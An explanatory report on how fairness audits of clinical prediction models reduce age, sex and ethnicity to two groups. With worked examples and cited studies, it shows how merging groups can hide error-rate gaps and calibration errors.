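# Binary age, sex and ethnicity groups in clinical fairness audits

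## What a clinical fairness audit measures

A fairness audit of a clinical prediction model checks whether the model performs differently for different groups of patients. The auditor groups patients by a sensitive attribute, such as age, sex or ethnicity, and calculates the model's error rates for each group. Auditors often binarise the attribute, which means reducing its many values to two groups, such as under 65 and 65 or over, male and female, or white and non-white. Using two groups makes comparison easier and estimates steadier, but it can hide large differences among patients in the same group.

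### From a risk score to a flag

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's data (blood tests, earlier diagnoses, age) and returns a probability, such as a 12% risk that a tumour is malignant. Someone must set a decision threshold before the probability can lead to a decision. Patients whose probability is at or above the threshold are flagged, and the flag prompts an action such as an operation, a home visit or an alarm on the ward.

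*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses a real model, ADNEX, as a case study. ADNEX estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, and surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold for choosing advanced surgery is 10%. Using it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer, and so treating the benefit of advanced surgery for her as nine times the harm of one unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries have considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. In a validation study of 894 women, ADNEX flagged 578 at the 10% threshold. Of those flagged, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Of the 316 women not flagged, 20 had cancer.

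### The measures, worked by hand

The table shows twenty imaginary patients, ten men and ten women, with each one's predicted risk and whether they turned out to have the condition. The decision threshold is 30%.

| Men: predicted risk | Men: condition | Women: predicted risk | Women: condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | yes | 65% | yes |
| 70% | yes | 50% | yes |
| 60% | no | 40% | no |
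| 50% | yes | 25% | yes |
| 45% | no | 20% | yes |
| 25% | no | 15% | no |
| 25% | no | 10% | no |
| 20% | yes | 10% | no |
| 15% | no | 10% | no |
| 10% | no | 5% | no |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the condition whom the model fails to flag. The model misses one of the four men with the condition, the man at 20%, so the men's FNR is 25%. It misses two of the four women with the condition, so the women's FNR is 50%. Many papers instead report the complement, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, which is called sensitivity or the true positive rate.

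The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. The model flags two of the six men without the condition (33%) and one of the six women without it (17%). Specificity is one minus the FPR. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is three of five men (60%) and two of three women (67%).

All of these change with the decision threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Pairing each of the four men who have the condition with each of the six who do not gives 24 pairs. The man with the condition has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC for men is 0.79. For women, the count is 22 of 24,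 or 0.92. Averaging these two figures does not give the AUC for all twenty patients, which also depends on pairs made up of a man and a woman.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The predicted risks average 40% for the men and 25% for the women, but four in ten of each group had the condition. Comparing averages is a crude check. A stricter one is to see whether about a fifth of the patients with a predicted risk of about 20% have the condition, which requires far more than ten patients.

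The model ranks the women more accurately than the men but misses more of the women who have the condition. The women's scores are all too low, and two women with the condition fall below the threshold. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on rank. Dividing every woman's score by ten would leave the women's AUC at 0.92, but the model would then flag none of them.

| Measure | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio, women to men |
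| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNR | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 2.0 |
| FPR | 33% | 17% | 17 points | 0.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% | 7 points | 1.1 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1.0 |

### What the errors cost

Auditors look past overall accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, because it can hide differences in the errors made for each group. In the last row of the table, accuracy is 70% for both sexes because the extra missed case among the women offsets the extra false alarm among the men. Accuracy is even less useful when a condition is rare. If two patients in a hundred have it, a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate but misses every case.

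Missed cases and false alarms harm patients in different ways. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) explain that a patient whose diabetes risk is missed gets no preventive care, while a false alarm uses up tests and appointments. If there are many false alarms, clinicians also learn to ignore real warnings. Which error matters more depends on how the model is used. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give priority to missed cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They cite a finding that in septic shock each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. They also treat false alarms as serious in models that predict death in hospital, because these can lead to a premature conversation with the family about the aims of treatment, or to more invasive care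 than the patient needs. An auditor therefore has to know what action a flag triggers before deciding which row of the table matters most.

### How auditors report a gap

A gap is the difference in a performance measure between two groups or, where there are several groups, between the highest and the lowest. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) compared five ethnic categories. The false negative rate ranged from 37.2% among Asian patients to 40.5% among patients in the "Other/Unknown" category. This gap of 3.3 percentage points was within the paper's ten-point tolerance, and the paper concluded that the model needed no correction. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study protocol from Oman, sets the same limit.

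Other auditors divide one group's figure by the other's. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* treats 1.0 as perfect equality and uses 0.8 to 1.2 as one of its tolerance bands. The same errors can fall inside or outside this band depending on whether the audit compares false negative rates (FNRs) or sensitivities. If a model misses 10% of cases in one group and 15% in another, the ratio of the FNRs is 1.5, which is outside the band, but the ratio of the sensitivities (85% to 90%) is 0.94, which is inside it.

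A third option is to report the worst group's figure and ask whether it is good enough. This might have been useful for the readmission model, which passed its audit while missing more than a third of the returning patients in every ethnic category. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) found more than sixty fairness metrics in the literature. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, they favour a minimum acceptable performance for all groups over equality regardless of the consequences. Few developers work that way yet. None of the studies reviewed in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* had set such a minimum in advance.

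Two named criteria come up constantly, both from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*:

- Equal opportunity: the true positive rate, and hence the FNR, is the same in every group.
- Equalised odds: the FNR and the FPR are both the same in every group.

Auditors often reduce equalised odds to one number, the larger of the two gaps, which is 25 points for the twenty patients. Matos and colleagues advise against this because a single figure obscures which error is at issue. The term is also used loosely. For example, a table in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes equalised odds as equal AUC, which is a different condition. Checking which quantity an auditor compared is safer than relying on its name.

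### A gap is not yet an injustice

The FNR and FPR can differ widely between groups even when every risk estimate is exactly right. For example, a model with such estimates might have a decision threshold of 30%. In one group, 100 patients have a 40% risk and another 100 have a 10% risk. Fifty of them will have the condition and the model flags forty of those, so the FNR is 20%. In a second group, 100 patients have a 40% risk and 300 have a 10% risk. Seventy will have the condition and the model misses the thirty with a 10% risk, so the FNR is 43%. The FPR, however, is lower in the second group, at 18% compared with 40% in the first.

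Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found this to be the usual situation in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They examined a range of ways groups can differ, and in none of them was even the best possible model guaranteed to perform equally across groups. The same pattern appears in a real audit, *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, which used Jordanian health records. At one fixed decision threshold, the model missed 24% of cases among women and 10% among men. Among people without the condition, it raised false alarms for 20% of women and 51% of men. The AUC was higher for women, and calibration was acceptable in both sexes. A different spread of risk among men and women could produce these figures, but so could other things, and the error rates alone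 are not enough to identify the cause.

Several researchers attributed differences in how well chest X-ray models perform for men and women to anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes later experiments on two widely used X-ray datasets that pointed instead to peculiarities of the datasets. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that a test using only the prediction, the outcome and the patient's group cannot always distinguish between two situations that people would judge quite differently, because both can produce identical data.

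A small gap between groups does not prove that an algorithm is fair, because auditors check predictions against recorded outcomes, and those records may be skewed. Chakradeo and colleagues describe an American algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than white patients who were just as ill. An auditor who compared its predictions with recorded costs could easily have judged it fair.

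Deciding whether a gap is unjust takes an argument beyond the figures. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, distinguish a descriptive sense of bias, in which a model is more accurate for some classes of people than for others, from a sense that implies somebody ought to do something about it. To judge whether a gap calls for action, Hoche and colleagues suggest weighing the size of the difference, how many patients it affects, how serious the consequences are, and whether it reflects clinical or biological facts that no developer could remove. They would leave a trivial difference alone even if it were statistically significant. Even a gap that is not unjust can be useful to know about. In the example with exact risks, a patient with the condition is twice as likely to go unflagged in the second group as in the first, whatever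 the reason, and a clinician who knows that can act on it.

### The cut-off and the decision threshold

In this report, a cut-off is the value at which an auditor splits a continuous attribute into two groups, such as 65 years for age. The decision threshold is the score at which a patient gets a flag. The literature uses the two terms interchangeably. For example, Chakradeo and colleagues write about age thresholds, while Roy and colleagues write about a cutoff on the score.

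Moving the decision threshold changes which patients the model flags, and so what happens to them. In the table of twenty, lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% means the model catches every case in both sexes. This closes the gap in FNR but widens the gap in FPR from 17 points to 50. Moving an age cut-off changes how the auditor groups patients but not who is flagged, though it can still change the measured gap.

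Hardt and colleagues defined equalised odds for attributes with any number of values, including continuous ones, but focused on the two-valued case because it contained the main difficulties. Roy and colleagues point out that a clinical audit may find no disparity because none exists, because the auditors tested the wrong features, or because a group was too small for the test to detect one. Reducing age, sex and ethnicity to two values each adds another possibility, that the disparity lies between patients in the same group, where the audit cannot detect it.

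## How age, sex and ethnicity are reduced to two groups

Before comparing error rates, an auditor has to turn each patient's record into group labels. The record usually gives age as a number, sex as a code and ethnicity as one entry from a list, and any of these may be blank. The auditor writes a rule for each attribute, and a program applies it to every patient. The table shows five imaginary patients before and after this step. The rules are "aged 65 or over", "male" and "white", with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

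| Patient | Age | Sex | Ethnicity | 65 or over | Male | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 66 | female | Bangladeshi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 91 | female | Chinese | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 64 | female | Bangladeshi | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 19 | male | White Irish | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 47 | male | (blank) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patients A and B now have the same labels, although they are 25 years apart and have different ethnic backgrounds. Patients A and C, who are two years apart, are in opposite age groups. Patient E's ethnicity is unknown, but a program that only checks whether the entry is "white" assigns him 0, the label for non-white. To avoid this, the auditor has to remove patients with blank entries first or give them their own group.

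Nobody can recover the original record from the last three columns. An auditor who keeps the record loses nothing, because they can apply a different rule to the same predictions in minutes. The detail is permanently lost when someone stores or shares only the binary columns, or publishes only two error rates. For example, readers can calculate the FNR for everyone over 65 if a paper gives the FNR and the number of patients with the condition for each of five age bands, but they cannot calculate the FNR for patients over 85 from the rate for everyone over 65 alone.

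### Binary, categorical and parallel formats

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for methods that reduce bias in models, describe three formats for sensitive attributes:

- Binary: there are two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. The audit can detect a difference between them. If the model treats only some members of the disadvantaged group badly, the audit understates the bias against those members.
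- Categorical: there can be any number of groups, including intersectional groups such as black women. The audit can detect a gap between any of them, but each group contains fewer people, so the estimates are less certain.
- Parallel: there are several attributes, and the auditor examines them one at a time. The audit can detect bias against women or against black people, but it can miss bias that affects only black women.

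A clinical audit may compare patients under 65 with those over 65, then male with female patients, then white with non-white patients. This treats each attribute separately and splits it into two groups, so the audit can miss differences within each group and differences that appear only when two attributes are combined.

Defrance and colleagues measured how much the format matters. They trained a neural network to predict who has public health insurance, using American census survey data on 1.1 million people, with sex, age and race as the sensitive attributes. For each group, they divided the group's average score by the overall average and noted how far the result was from 1. The table gives the figure for the group furthest from 1 in each format. The second row includes only people who had public insurance.

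| Furthest group's distance from the overall average | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, everyone | 4.6% | 17% | 48% |
| Average score, people with public insurance | 2.1% | 22% | 31% |

The model is the same in every column. An auditor who saw only the binary figures would probably call it fair, but the intersectional figures include a group whose average score is about 50% above or below the overall average. Chance is unlikely to explain much of this difference in such a large dataset. Even the intersectional groups were fairly coarse, because Defrance and colleagues split age at its average and merged the smaller racial categories to keep statistical power.

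### Two clinical audits

*Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that predicts whether an adult will be admitted to hospital within a year. The model uses 13 demographic and social facts, such as age, housing and food insecurity. The data covered 17,857 patients at University of Florida Health, of whom 4.2% were admitted.

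For the audit, Gou and colleagues labelled patients under 65 "young" and the rest "old". They also compared men with women, and non-Hispanic Black patients and Hispanic patients each with non-Hispanic white patients. They made no comparison for the 1,177 patients (6.6%) whose ethnicity was "other" or unknown. In each pair, they called one group protected and the other privileged, divided the protected group's false negative rate by the privileged group's, and treated a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.25 as a sign of unfairness.

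Because so few patients went into hospital, the team trained three versions of the model. One used all the training data as it stood, one repeated the records of patients who had been in hospital, and one discarded most of the records of those who had not. The age comparison came out very differently for each:

| Training data | FNR, under 65 | FNR, 65 and over | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
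| Unaltered | 99.9% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Hospital cases repeated | 64.2% | 42.3% | 1.52 |
| Other cases discarded | 48.2% | 23.2% | 2.08 |

Gou and colleagues describe the first version as the most balanced across demographic groups. It passed the age test because it missed nearly every case in both groups, so the ratio was almost certain to be close to 1. The third version failed the test, but it found about half of the younger patients who were admitted to hospital and three quarters of the older ones.

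The ethnic comparisons were more informative because they kept more than two groups. The third version missed 38.8% of cases among white patients, 37.5% among Black patients and 53.6% among Hispanic patients. A white and non-white split would have combined the Black and Hispanic rates. Because the data included three times as many Black patients as Hispanic patients, the combined rate would probably have been closer to 37.5%, and the much higher rate among Hispanic patients would have been hard to see.

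A Scottish paper, *Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024), also splits age at 65. It describes a model that predicts death within 12 months among patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The team developed the model on the records of about 57,500 patients in the Glasgow area. It flagged a much larger share of patients over 65 than under 65, so it raised fewer false alarms among the younger patients but missed more of their deaths. The team accepted this difference because the risk of death rises with age. But the risk also rises between 66 and 90, and readers can't tell from one figure for everyone over 65 how the model performs at different ages within that group.

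Burns and colleagues kept ten groups for deprivation. Their dataset already placed each patient's postcode in one of the ten bands of Scotland's official deprivation index. The model flagged people from more affluent areas more often, so it caught more of the deaths there but also raised more false alarms. The difference in missed deaths was slight at low decision thresholds and grew at higher ones. This finding from the ten-group comparison was one reason the team chose a threshold of 25%, the lowest of the three it compared.

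Burns and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups. Ethnicity was missing for 16.3% of patients and recorded as white for 82.3%. The remaining 1.4%, about 800 people, covered every other ethnicity. The team had set aside 15% of patients for testing, so the test set would have included only about 120 of these people. Merging them into one non-white group would have produced a very uncertain estimate for a group whose members had little in common.

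### Where the age cut-offs come from

Neither team explained why it chose 65. Most Americans qualify for Medicare at 65, and it was for decades the state pension age for men in Britain, but eligibility for either has no obvious connection with how well a model predicts death or a hospital admission.

Another common cut-off, 25, is easier to trace. It comes from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people that researchers often use to test fairness methods. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the people in it applied for loans at a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) attributes the split at 25 to work by Kamiran and Calders from 2009. The split puts 190 applicants aged 25 or under in one group and 810 older applicants in the other.

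Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, explain that earlier researchers split age in this dataset because their methods could not handle a continuous attribute. Raff and colleagues used the same split so that they could compare their results with the earlier ones. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) kept the cut-off at 25, by then a convention, for the same reason.

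Results are comparable only if researchers use the same groups, and they have not done so even with German Credit. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) put people under 25 in the same group as people over 60 and compared them with everyone in between. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) used four bands: under 30, 30 to 40, 40 to 50 and over 50. Among papers that use a single cut-off at 25, some count applicants aged exactly 25 as young and others count them as old.

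Researchers also disagree about how to group ages in Heritage Health, a dataset for predicting time spent in hospital. Raff and colleagues split it at 65, following earlier work, while *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) treats people over 60 as the disadvantaged group. In German Credit, the young are usually the disadvantaged group, and Gou and colleagues treated patients under 65 as disadvantaged.

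Another approach is to take the cut-off from the data, for example by splitting at the average or median age. This avoids very unequal groups, but the meaning of "old" changes from one dataset to the next. The median age was about 46 in the Florida cohort and above 65 in the Glasgow cohort, where 61% of patients were over 65. With a median split, a 55-year-old would count as old in Florida but young in Glasgow.

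Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, treat how to group people by age as an unsolved problem. They ask whether each year of age should be its own group or a few broad bands are enough, and whether the boundaries should come from the distribution of the data or from how society usually divides people by age. They regard these as social decisions that developers cannot settle by technical means alone.

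The binary split of ethnicity has also become a default. Adult, an American dataset for predicting income, is another standard test for fairness methods. *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) uses it with race reduced to white and non-white, following the default settings of AI Fairness 360, a widely used software toolkit. Anyone who keeps those settings uses the same grouping, whether or not it suits their question.

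### Why auditors use two groups

Many fairness measures compare exactly two groups, by subtracting one group's figure from the other's or dividing one by the other. Regoli and colleagues note that most research on fairness in machine learning considers one sensitive attribute at a time and usually assumes that it has two values. An auditor with five ethnic groups must make several comparisons, find a different measure or merge the groups, and merging takes the least work.

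A ratio also requires the auditor to choose which group's figure to divide by, and with some tolerance bands this choice affects the verdict. The audit of delayed hospital discharges used a band of 0.8 to 1.2. If one group's FNR is 1.22 times the other's, the ratio is outside that band, but dividing the other way round gives 0.82, which is inside it. The band used by Gou and colleagues, 0.8 to 1.25, avoids this problem because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

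The figure of 0.8 matches the "four-fifths rule", which people often associate with American law on disparate impact (policies that look neutral but harm a protected group). Matos and colleagues caution that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to represent that law. A ratio inside the band therefore does not prove that a model is lawful.

Software limits used to be a stronger reason for binarising than they are now. Defrance and colleagues tested ten methods for reducing bias, and nine of them accept more than two groups, though only two can handle several attributes in parallel. Many of the methods cannot use a continuous attribute, so the benchmark splits age in two. These limits are therefore a weak reason for merging ethnic groups and a better one for dividing age into bands, but they do not explain why there should be only two bands.

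The law lists attributes for auditors to examine but gives less guidance on how to divide people into groups. Regoli and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by age but leaves open whether a lender should check every year of age or a few broad bands. Protection also varies by setting. In the European Union, the directive on race and ethnic origin covers healthcare, while the directive on age covers only work. A hospital may have good reasons to compare patients under and over 65, but neither directive sets that cutoff.

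Using two groups also makes results easier to read. Burns and colleagues plotted three measures at three decision thresholds, which takes 18 values for two age groups and 90 for ten bands of deprivation. Simplicity can also influence which attribute researchers study. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) uses sex in its first experiments partly because it is "a simple binary criterion", and partly because the dataset contained plenty of both men and women. Auditors may also merge groups because the finer ones are too small for reliable estimates, or because publishing results for a handful of patients could identify them.

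### Measures that accept more than two groups

Matos and colleagues collected 62 fairness metrics, only 18 of which were designed for healthcare. Sixty compare groups, and two compare individuals. They found that when an attribute has more than two values, it is often unclear how to calculate a metric or interpret one that somebody else has calculated. This helps explain why clinical researchers might reduce attributes to two groups, but the review covers metrics rather than audits, so it does not show how often they do.

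How many groups a metric can handle depends on how it is built:

| Type of attribute | Suitable measures | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups | Difference or ratio between the groups | Cannot show variation inside either group |
| Several groups | Worst group's result; gap between highest and lowest; spread across all groups | One small group can determine the result, or the figure is hard to interpret |
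| Continuous, such as age in years | Correlation with the score; largest gap at any cut-off | Can miss some patterns |

When comparing several groups, Matos and colleagues accept the worst group's sensitivity and the largest difference in sensitivity between groups as measures. They advise caution with both because a group with few patients can have an extreme result by chance, which would then set the value of the measure. They advise against measures of spread, such as the standard deviation of sensitivity across groups, because these are complicated and researchers have not studied their behaviour enough.

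An auditor can also choose one reference group and compare every other group with it. Matos and colleagues describe a study that did this for 13,737 patients in eight American hospitals. It tested the Deterioration Index, a commercial model that estimates which hospital patients are about to become seriously ill, and divided each group's AUC by the reference group's. Most ratios were above 1, but the ratio was 0.93 for patients who had chosen not to disclose their ethnicity. An auditor who had removed those patients, or merged them with others, would not have found this lower ratio.

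Buyl and De Bie show that an auditor can avoid grouping people by age. In a dataset of bank customers, they measured the correlation between a model's score and age in years, and also tested a version with two age groups. The correlation uses each person's exact age but detects only a straight-line trend. If a clinical model gave unduly low scores to both the youngest and the oldest patients, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

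Raff and colleagues propose trying every possible cut-off and reporting the largest gap. They define the gap at each cut-off as the difference in average score between people below it and everyone else. The largest gap is at least as large as the gap at 65 or any other age, so an auditor cannot make a model look fairer by picking a convenient cut-off. But each comparison still involves only two groups. If the model performs badly only for patients in their fifties, every cut-off groups them with people who are much younger or much older.

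### What reporting guidelines say

Researchers publishing clinical prediction studies can consult TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on the minimum that a paper about a prediction model should report, and STANDING Together, a set of consensus recommendations on bias and transparency in health datasets. Matos and colleagues found that both offer only cautious guidance on fairness definitions and metrics, with little detail, and attributed this to researchers' limited understanding of the metrics.

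Their own advice goes further, which is to start with groups defined by clinically relevant attributes, then define and justify every design decision that concerns fairness, in addition to following TRIPOD+AI. They also want patients, clinicians and carers to help decide what fairness means for a given model. An auditor who followed this advice would justify splitting age at 65 and report how the audit handled patients whose ethnicity was missing.

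## What merging groups does to an error rate

When an auditor merges several fine groups, the error rate of the coarse group is a weighted average of their rates. A high rate in one fine group and a low rate in another can therefore average out to an unremarkable one. The weighted average applies to the FNR, the FPR and most other rates that come from counting patients, but not to the AUC.

### The coarse rate as a weighted average

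The table shows three imaginary fine groups, A, B and C, and the coarse group an auditor gets by merging them. A "case" is a patient with the condition.

| | A | B | C | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 400 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Cases | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 12 | 16 | 38 |
| FNR | 10% | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| Patients without the condition | 300 | 240 | 960 | 1,500 |
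| False alarms | 60 | 12 | 96 | 168 |
| FPR | 20% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Flagged patients | 150 | 60 | 120 | 330 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 80% | 20% | 49% |

The model misses 10, 12 and 16 cases, which makes 38 of 200, or 19%. The number of missed cases in a group is its number of cases multiplied by its FNR, so the same calculation is:

(100 × 10% + 60 × 20% + 40 × 40%) ÷ 200 = 50% × 10% + 30% × 20% + 20% × 40% = 19%

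The weights of 50%, 30% and 20% are the groups' shares of the cases. In general, if the fine groups have P₁, P₂, … cases and P is the total:

coarse FNR = (P₁ ÷ P) × FNR₁ + (P₂ ÷ P) × FNR₂ + …

The same reasoning works for any rate that divides one count by another. Each group's weight is its share of the denominator, which is the number of patients without the condition for the FPR and the number of flagged patients for positive predictive value.

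A fine group can therefore have a large weight in one measure and a small weight in another. Group C has 59% of the patients and 64% of those without the condition, but only 20% of the cases, so its FNR of 40%, the worst in the table, has the smallest weight in the merged FNR. Weighting the groups by number of patients would wrongly give a merged FNR of 29%. Roy and colleagues make the related point that only patients with the condition help to estimate a true positive rate. Group C therefore has the smallest sample for estimating that rate, even though it has the most patients.

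Suppose the model also misses 19% of cases among white patients, and the auditor has merged A, B and C as "non-white". The audit then shows no gap between white and non-white patients, even though the miss rates for groups A and C differ by 30 percentage points.

Something similar could have happened in the Florida audit by Gou and colleagues. If Black and Hispanic admissions were in the same three-to-one ratio as Black and Hispanic patients, the merged FNR would be about 41.5%. An audit comparing white and non-white patients would then report a gap of less than 3 points, even though the gap between Black and Hispanic patients was 16 points.

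A coarse group's error rate also puts only a loose limit on how badly a model can perform for a small group within it. If a fine group has a tenth of the cases and the model misses all of them, the coarse FNR can still be 19%. The fine group adds 10 points, and an FNR of 10% among everyone else adds the other 9.

### How the case mix moves the rate

The weights depend on a hospital's patients, so two hospitals can use the same model, with the same FNR in each fine group, and still have different coarse rates. In the next table, the fine groups' FNRs stay at 10%, 20% and 40%, and only the number of cases in each group changes. The FNR for white patients is 19% throughout.

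| Hospital | Cases in A, B and C | Non-white FNR | Compared with white patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100, 60, 40 | 19% | equal |
| Second | 40, 60, 100 | 28% | 9 points higher |
| Third | 160, 30, 10 | 13% | 6 points lower |

An audit at the second hospital would find that the model disadvantages non-white patients, while one at the third would find the opposite. Both figures are correct, but another hospital could not rely on either as a fixed property of the model.

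The coarse rate can improve even when the model gets worse in every fine group. Suppose the first hospital's case mix comes to resemble the third's while the FNR rises by two points in each fine group, to 12%, 22% and 42%. The model now misses 30 of 200 cases, so the coarse FNR has fallen from 19% to 15%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The case mix also matters when researchers apply a published result to a new population. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, explain that the usual adjustment for a different prevalence (the share of people who have the condition) assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. Sensitivity is one minus the FNR, so in the example the coarse group's sensitivity would be 81% at the first hospital and 72% at the second. The assumption fails for the coarse group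 even though it holds exactly for A, B and C.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) used constructed examples to show that positive predictive value also varies with prevalence, even when sensitivity and specificity are fixed. In group C, 4% of patients have the condition, and 20% of flagged patients have it. If 20% of the group had the condition, the same FNR and FPR would give a positive predictive value of 60%. A change in prevalence therefore changes both the fine groups' positive predictive values and the weights that combine them.

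### Why splitting groups cannot narrow the gap

A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest value in it or lower than the lowest, so splitting groups further can never reduce the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

To prove this, take the coarse group with the highest FNR. Its rate is an average of the rates of the fine groups inside it, so at least one of them has a rate at least as high. Likewise, the coarse group with the lowest FNR contains at least one fine group with a rate at least as low. These two fine groups differ by at least as much as the two coarse groups do, so the gap across all the fine groups is at least as large as the gap across the coarse groups.

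The two gaps are equal only when all the fine groups within the highest-rate coarse group have the same error rate, and likewise within the lowest-rate coarse group. Otherwise, the coarse gap is smaller than the fine gap.

The proof uses only the averaging rule, so it also covers the FPR and positive predictive value. The same reasoning shows that splitting groups cannot improve the worst group's rate or reduce the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. Splitting also cannot reduce the usual one-number summary of equalised odds, because neither of the two gaps used to calculate it can shrink.

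*CardioMeta* (2026), a paper on a model that predicts diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, reports results for three age bands that illustrate the rule. For cardiovascular disease, the FNR was 26.8% at ages 18 to 44, 28.9% at 45 to 64 and 32.6% at 65 and over, a gap of 5.8 points between the youngest and oldest bands. Merging the two younger bands must give a rate between 26.8% and 28.9%, so an audit with a single cut-off at 65 would find a gap of 3.7 to 5.8 points. With a single cut-off at 45, the gap would be 2.1 to 5.8 points. The exact figures depend on how many cases each band contains. Cardiovascular disease is much rarer in young adults, so the gap with a cut-off at 65 would probably be close to 3.7 points.

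The rule holds only if each fine group lies entirely inside one coarse group, so it does not apply to moving an age cut-off from 65 to 50, which regroups patients without splitting existing groups. It also holds only if the auditor keeps every case. The gap can shrink if an auditor splits "non-white" into five groups and then discards the two smallest, or leaves out patients whose ethnicity is unknown.

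It also does not cover every summary of several groups. Suppose two coarse groups have FNRs of 10% and 30%, and the auditor splits the second into two groups with FNRs of 30% each. The highest-to-lowest gap stays at 20 points, but the average difference between pairs of groups falls from 20 points to about 13, because one of the three pairs has no difference.

A wider gap after splitting is also weak evidence of unequal performance, because chance variation in small groups widens gaps too. If every patient with the condition were a separate group, each group's FNR would be either 0% or 100%, and the gap would be 100 points for any model that detects at least one case and misses at least one.

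### Splitting the variance

The gap depends on only two groups, whereas a variance uses all of them. To calculate it, the auditor takes each fine group's distance from the overall FNR, squares it, and averages the squares, weighting each group by its share of the cases. The result splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between coarse groups + average variance within coarse groups

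The split works because the difference between a fine group's rate and the overall rate is the sum of two steps, one from the overall rate to the coarse group's rate and one from there to the fine group's rate. Squaring this sum gives the square of each step plus twice their product. Within any coarse group, the second steps average to zero, so the products cancel.

The table applies this to the three hospitals, assuming that each also has 200 white patients with the condition and that the model's FNR is the same for all white patients. The unit is squared percentage points.

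| Hospital | Total variance | Between coarse groups | Within coarse groups | Share a binary audit can detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 64.5 | 0 | 64.5 | 0% |
| Second | 98.25 | 20.25 | 78 | 21% |
| Third | 34.5 | 9 | 25.5 | 26% |

Even at the second hospital, where the binary audit finds a 9-point gap, almost four fifths of the variance is within the non-white group. Splitting that group would move variance from the "within" column to the "between" column without changing the total.

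Researchers also use "within-group variation" for differences between individual patients, which gives very different percentages. Each case is either missed or caught, so with an overall FNR of 19%, the variance of individual results is 1,539 squared percentage points. At the first hospital, differences between the fine groups account for only 64.5 of these, or about 4%. The other 96% of the variation is within the fine groups, even though the model misses cases in group C four times as often as in group A.

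### Calibration errors that cancel

Merging groups can dilute a high false negative rate (FNR) but cannot cancel it out, because no group's FNR can be negative. Calibration errors can cancel out if predicted risks are too high in one group and too low in another.

Suppose the model gives a predicted risk of 30% to 100 patients in each of two fine groups. In the first group, 20 patients have the condition, and in the second, 40 do. The predictions are 10 percentage points too high for the first group and 10 too low for the second. In the merged group, 60 of 200 patients have the condition, which matches the predicted 30%.

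Calibration plots, which compare predicted and observed risk at each level of prediction, may not reveal these errors. If the errors cancel at every level, the plot for the merged group will look perfect. But with a decision threshold of 35%, the model would flag nobody in either group, even though patients in the second group have a true risk of 40%.

Many papers summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort patients into bins by predicted risk, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences over all patients. Here, the error is 10 points for each of the two fine groups but zero for the merged group, so the merged value is not an average of their values.

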